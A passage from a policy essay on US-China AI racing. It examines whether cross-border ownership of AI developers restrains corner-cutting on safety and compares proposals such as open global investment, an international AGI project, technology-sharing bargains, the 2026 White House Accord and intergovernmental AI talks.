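### Is any of this an effect of ownership?

Chinese and American developers differ in several ways that would affect their safety practice even if they had the same owners.

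Domestic competition is intense in both countries. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. A Chinese developer would therefore feel pressure to release quickly even without American rivals.

Government rules shape what companies do and publish. Chinese regulation mostly covers applications and content. Since April 2026 it has also required companies to set up ethics committees, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The Future of Life Institute attributes much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades to such rules. American companies publish frameworks partly because California and the European Union now expect them to.

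Chips are scarce in China, which leaves developers less computing power for tests and makes their models less capable. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may lag by up to nine months. A less capable model may need fewer tests for dangerous abilities, so a Chinese developer could test less than a US one without being more reckless.

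Chinese developers also release the weights of many of their best models, and anyone who runs such a model can remove its safeguards. This gives developers less reason to spend months perfecting those safeguards. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that some analysts expect Beijing to tighten its rules on such releases.

#### Comparing developers by who funded them

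Comparing Chinese developers with each other removes some of these differences, since they face the same government and similar chip shortages.

| Developer | Who has funded or owned it | Grade in December 2025 | Grade in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong, many of them American | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | Mostly Chinese investors, including state funds, until it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 | D | D- |
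| DeepSeek | The hedge fund High-Flyer, which its founder Liang Wenfeng co-founded | D | F |

DeepSeek is the natural comparison because it grew without foreign investors. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes it as a High-Flyer subsidiary. DeepSeek's grade fell the most, whereas the grades of companies that had American investors should have fallen further if losing those investors made developers careless.

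That isn't good evidence against the restraint claim either, because Alibaba kept its American shareholders throughout these months and most American venture money had left China years earlier. The company without foreign owners has the lowest grade in the table, which could support the claim, but Z.ai, with mostly Chinese backers, scores as well as Alibaba and has gone further in delaying a release for safety reasons. The delay came after Z.ai's Hong Kong listing, when foreigners could buy its shares, but nothing suggests that they asked for it.

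ByteDance would be a better test because it has large American shareholders, but the institute doesn't grade it. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had set up a new safety department, but Z.ai and DeepSeek were also doing more safety work by then, so ByteDance's American shareholders may not have influenced that decision.

None of this evidence identifies an effect of ownership, and an effect of the size the race model predicts would probably be too small to show up in grades like these. Even if one Chinese developer had held all of 2025's Chinese investment in America as shares in a leading lab, the lab's safety in the model would have risen by only 0.002. That is less than 0.01 of a point on the grades' scale of 0 to 4.3, where the smallest step between two passing grades is about 0.3. A 25% stake would raise safety by 0.1, or about 0.43 of a point, which is roughly the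 difference between Alibaba's and DeepSeek's grades.

To find a smaller effect, researchers would need to know how many weeks each developer spent testing each model before and after particular investors left. Companies have those records but don't publish them.

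## Proposals to restrain racing with shared ownership or without it

American and Chinese investors have probably never owned enough of each other's AI companies to restrain a race. Bostrom's 2025 proposal, open global investment, would deliberately create much larger stakes. Other proposals try to slow the race or make it safer through treaties, shared technology or audits, and most of these would work without cross-border ownership.

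### Open global investment

In Bostrom's model, one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments around the world can buy their shares, and the host government sets the safety rules. Bostrom thinks the world was already fairly close to this in June 2025. Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, and SoftBank's shareholders indirectly owned a little of the private AI companies it had invested in. He wants to move further in that direction, and above all to avoid nationalization.

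His most detailed example is a single publicly listed American company. The US government would subsidize it, hinder its competitors and let it buy them. Rival countries could each own up to about 20 percent. Shares with more votes could go only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI, so Washington could offer a rival more say over the company in return for accepting those rules.

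Bostrom compares open investment with the likely alternatives to argue that it would calm a race. If the United States ran AGI as a government project, 95.8 percent of the world's population would own none of it. A rival power would then have to build its own system, sabotage the American one or go without. Under open investment, the rival could collect part of the profits instead. Its officials and business leaders could also buy shares themselves, which would give them a personal reason to avoid a confrontation.

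Personal holdings would address the problem that dividends usually go to funds rather than officials, but Beijing seems to regard such holdings as a weakness. In 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Communist Party would block promotions for senior officials whose spouses or children held significant assets abroad. The newspaper linked the policy to the sanctions Western governments had just imposed on Russia's elite.

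Bostrom claims only that owning shares might reduce the "urgency or scale" of rival projects at the margins. He doesn't expect rivals to give up those projects. They might keep them even if they had invested heavily and trusted Washington to respect their shares, because the United States could still refuse to sell them its best AI. Shareholders who were refused it would fall behind militarily even while they collected dividends.

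His one exception is that, if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous, the prospect of a share in someone else's success might persuade a rival to stop. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth 100 unless a disaster destroys it. A state that races has an even chance of winning, and a lone leader would run a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the state owns a fifth of the leader, it can expect 16 from stepping back, so racing is the worse choice only if it carries a disaster risk above 68 percent. With no shares, the state gets nothing from stepping back, so it races whatever the risk.

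### Objections to open investment

#### Shareholders may want speed

Investors have mostly asked AI companies for growth, and foreign investors may do the same. Bostrom replies that the host government could still halt development until a company met the government's safety standards. He also expects shareholders to ask for more than profit, because AGI would affect them in many other ways.

The first reply is stronger, but it relies on regulation for safety inside the company, so foreign shareholding would matter only for how the rival behaves.

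Critics also object that the model rewards founders and early investors who may have made the world more dangerous by starting the race. A government could tax very large gains more heavily without abandoning the model, though a tax close to 100 percent would amount to confiscation.

#### The host government can take the shares

A foreign stake is worth most when the company is close to building something very powerful, which is also when the host government has most reason to seize it. Bostrom suggests protecting foreign investors through public promises, laws and treaties, and by keeping some of the company's data centres and intellectual property abroad.

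He also suggests remote kill switches. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signal to the American data centres, which would shut down if too few signals arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four signals to keep running, any six countries could stop them by withholding their signals. China could not veto the project alone, but it would also need five other governments to help it retaliate if the US froze only Chinese shares.

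A kill switch might also come too late, because a government that had already copied the model to a military data centre could keep using it there after the other data centres shut down. The danger doesn't come only from the US, since Beijing made Meta give up Manus months after the purchase.

#### Security rules keep rivals out

Bostrom acknowledges that investors from countries on bad terms with the United States might need special waivers. Policy has since become more restrictive, and banks have turned away Chinese orders for shares in SpaceX and Anthropic. Bostrom's comparison with defence companies suggests that this would be hard to reverse. The US government already limits foreigners' ownership, votes and access to information in firms that make weapons. As AI becomes more important to the military, officials will have more reason to treat its developers the same way, so Chinese shareholding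 would be hardest to arrange when the race was most dangerous.

#### Several companies would still race

Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several should develop AGI. If there are several, investors can own shares in all of them, but American developers already share many owners and still compete hard.

Merging the leading American developers into a single company would remove the competition between them, which matters more in the race model than foreign shareholding does. Suppose the best American developer leads another American developer by 0.1 and the best Chinese developer by 0.3, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety is then 0.1. If the two American companies merge, the Chinese developer becomes the runner-up and safety rises to 0.3. If the Chinese developer then buys 20 percent of the merged company, safety rises only to 0.375. Most of the benefit comes from the merger,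 which Washington could allow without admitting any foreign shareholders. However, the merger would put a dangerous amount of power in one company.

### An international project

The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a project that several governments own and oversee. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note from his research group, Forethought, models the project on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built a global satellite network. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project.

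| | Bostrom's single company | Forethought's project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can own part of it | Almost anyone, including rival governments | Countries, companies and individuals, with most of it reserved for the founders |
| Who votes | Shareholders, according to their class of shares | Countries only, with 52 percent for the United States |
| What a rival must do for its share | Buy it | Stop training frontier models, or join the project |
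| What happens to other projects | The United States suppresses them at home and presses other countries to do so | Members ban them, and countries that continue lose AI-related trade |
| Protection against an American takeover | Assets abroad, treaties and kill switches | Half of the data centres abroad, kill switches, and model files split among the founders |

The project's main attraction is that it could pause for a few months at a critical point if it had no close competitor. Forethought considers even a short pause hugely valuable. To get far enough ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. AGI would arrive sooner, but its developers would have more freedom to pause.

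Countries that stayed out of the project but stopped training frontier models would share 10 percent of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, China would get about 1 percent. In the race model, a stake of that size raises the leader's safety from 0.300 to 0.303. China could buy more, but the founders would hold 67 percent of the equity, enough for the two-thirds majority that major decisions require. The project therefore relies much more on cutting off trade with countries that keep racing than on making them owners.

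Forethought lists slow decisions, incompetence and the abuse of concentrated power among the dangers. Bostrom adds that a project with staff from many countries would find it hard to keep its work secret. He also points out that Intelsat never had a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network, Intersputnik. China might do the same. Forethought would encourage China to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly for that reason. But Forethought doesn't think Washington would accept China as a founder.

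Excluding China could make it more dangerous even as it fell further behind. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a bitter and fairly capable laggard cuts corners for a chance of winning. Bostrom's plan would give such a rival a larger reward for patience, and Forethought's would give the leader more time if the rival rushed anyway. Neither plan would help much if China refused to stop and the United States refused to let it buy shares.

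### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could instead give its rival useful technology, as long as the rival stops pursuing the most dangerous kind. Stafford and Trager (2022) work out in *The IAEA Solution* when both sides would keep such a bargain without anyone to enforce it.

In their model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for AI research. Research sometimes produces an ordinary advance, which permanently benefits its owner, and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Any advance might turn out to be transformative AI. The first state to develop it gains a large benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

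Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The leader gets a clear path to transformative AI, and the laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested. Having only one state experiment reduces the number of accidents.

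#### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

If ordinary advances aren't worth much, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up anyway. If they are worth more, it keeps researching however far behind it is, and a bargain may then be possible only at certain distances. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples:

- When the laggard is one discovery behind, it would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning.
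- When it is two behind, both states prefer the bargain.
- When it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race than share.

Raising the stakes can help by giving the leader more reason to share. In this example, a state that loses the race is worse off by 4 in every later period. If it were worse off by only 1, the leader would have less to fear from a race and wouldn't share at any distance.

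#### Why paying the laggard can fail

Paying a laggard in money rather than technology does not keep it from racing. A laggard that takes the money and does no research falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes. Suppose the leader would stop paying once it was six discoveries ahead, because the laggard could no longer threaten it. When the gap reaches five, the laggard can see that the payments are about to end, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at five, which gives the laggard a reason to race at four. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the deal fails from the start. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can keep the money and race.

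Payments unravel in this way when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. Technology sharing can last under those conditions because the laggard never loses its ability to race. When discoveries are rare, payments can last long enough to be worth accepting, and in some cases only payments work.

Stafford and Trager don't discuss shares, but dividends are also payments to a laggard. They note that payments can work if some authority enforces the contract, and a shareholder does have a legal claim. But no court has authority over both the American and Chinese governments. If an American company pulled far ahead, Washington could freeze Chinese shares, and China would have little left to threaten it with. The Windfall Clause has the same weakness. Technology that the laggard has already learned is much harder to take back.

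#### Nuclear power for nuclear restraint

Stafford and Trager compare their bargain with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Several countries that could have built them within a decade objected, and the final treaty promised access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

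It is uncertain how much the treaty itself limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because American alliances also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less need for their own. Some historians doubt that the United States saw the treaty as an exchange, and some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

#### Would it work between the United States and China?

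Such a bargain would require China to give up the race for the most advanced AI, and nothing suggests that it would. The United States would also have to share technology that its policy is to withhold. It may also be too late for a bargain. The arrangement works when no single advance is likely to be decisive, so it could collapse if either government thought transformative AI was only a few steps away.

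A narrower exchange seems more realistic. American developers could share methods for testing and controlling models, which Chinese companies could use without catching up much in capability. Sharing them could reduce accidents even if China promised nothing in return.

### The White House Accord

The main new American agreement of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

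The companies first agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of the year, each must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, although the White House has considered making the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

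Audits could still reduce corner-cutting if companies skip tests mainly because they expect their rivals to. Suppose a company's payoff is 10 if both it and its rival are careful, 2 if only it is careful, 8 if only it cuts corners, and 5 if both do. Under the condition Askell and colleagues give, the company stays careful if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to be careful. A trustworthy audit that raised this estimate from 50 to 80 percent would change its decision. But if its payoff from being the only one to cut corners were 11, the company would cut corners however much it trusted its rival, and only a penalty would help.

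The accord can do this only among the companies that signed it. It gives American developers no information about how carefully DeepSeek or Alibaba tests, and it would let all six move faster as long as they kept up their audits.

### Talks between governments

#### The American and Chinese dialogue

The two governments held their first AI dialogue of this kind in September 2026, shortly before President Xi visited Washington. At the summit, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next meeting was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's account put more emphasis on cooperating to prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

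US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to the narrower exchange of safety methods described above, but neither side has committed to slowing down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

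A week after the speech, the governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel resembles the Cold War hotline and accident agreements more than the treaties that limited missiles. It might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't give developers in either country more time for testing.

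#### The British plan

Britain wants a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and hopes to use that year to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks could matter most for racing, because they could give American and Chinese companies some evidence of how careful the other side is being.

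The G20 has so far been more interested in growth. Its *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which came out of a September meeting in North Carolina, opens with AI's promise for productivity and industry. The United States may also resist. In February, its delegation to a summit in India spoke of rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

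### Does financial separation make agreements harder?

No one seems to have tested directly whether economic ties help restrain racing. The best evidence that they do comes from where the first AI dialogue took place. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that it was part of the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, where negotiators also discussed tariffs and a new council on investment. Officials who already met regularly about business could add AI to the agenda. If the countries had much less business to discuss, they might meet less often.

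Trade alone gives the US and China plenty to discuss, and investment in AI companies is a tiny part of their relationship. Bessent's department proposed its ban on private investment in Chinese AI developers on 22 October, and less than three weeks later he was describing the next round of AI talks.

Investment limits can help negotiators, because each side can offer to relax its own. Washington could narrow its proposed ban in return for Chinese safety testing, and Beijing could make a similar offer with its draft export controls. Washington will find that offer harder to make once the Treasury's rule is final. Neither government appears to have proposed such a trade, and financial separation leaves fewer investors with a reason to lobby for one.

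Verification depends less on ownership than it might seem. An American investor on the board of a Chinese developer could learn about its plans, but would normally have a duty to keep them confidential. Stafford and Trager find that a bargain can sometimes hold even when one side can't monitor the other, especially if accidents are damaging and transformative AI is far off. They also argue that large-scale cheating would probably show up in hiring and purchases. Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, so they have to publish accounts whoever owns their shares. Those accounts can show how much a company spends on computing, but the other side would need inspectors or auditors with access to the model itself to find out whether it was tested properly.
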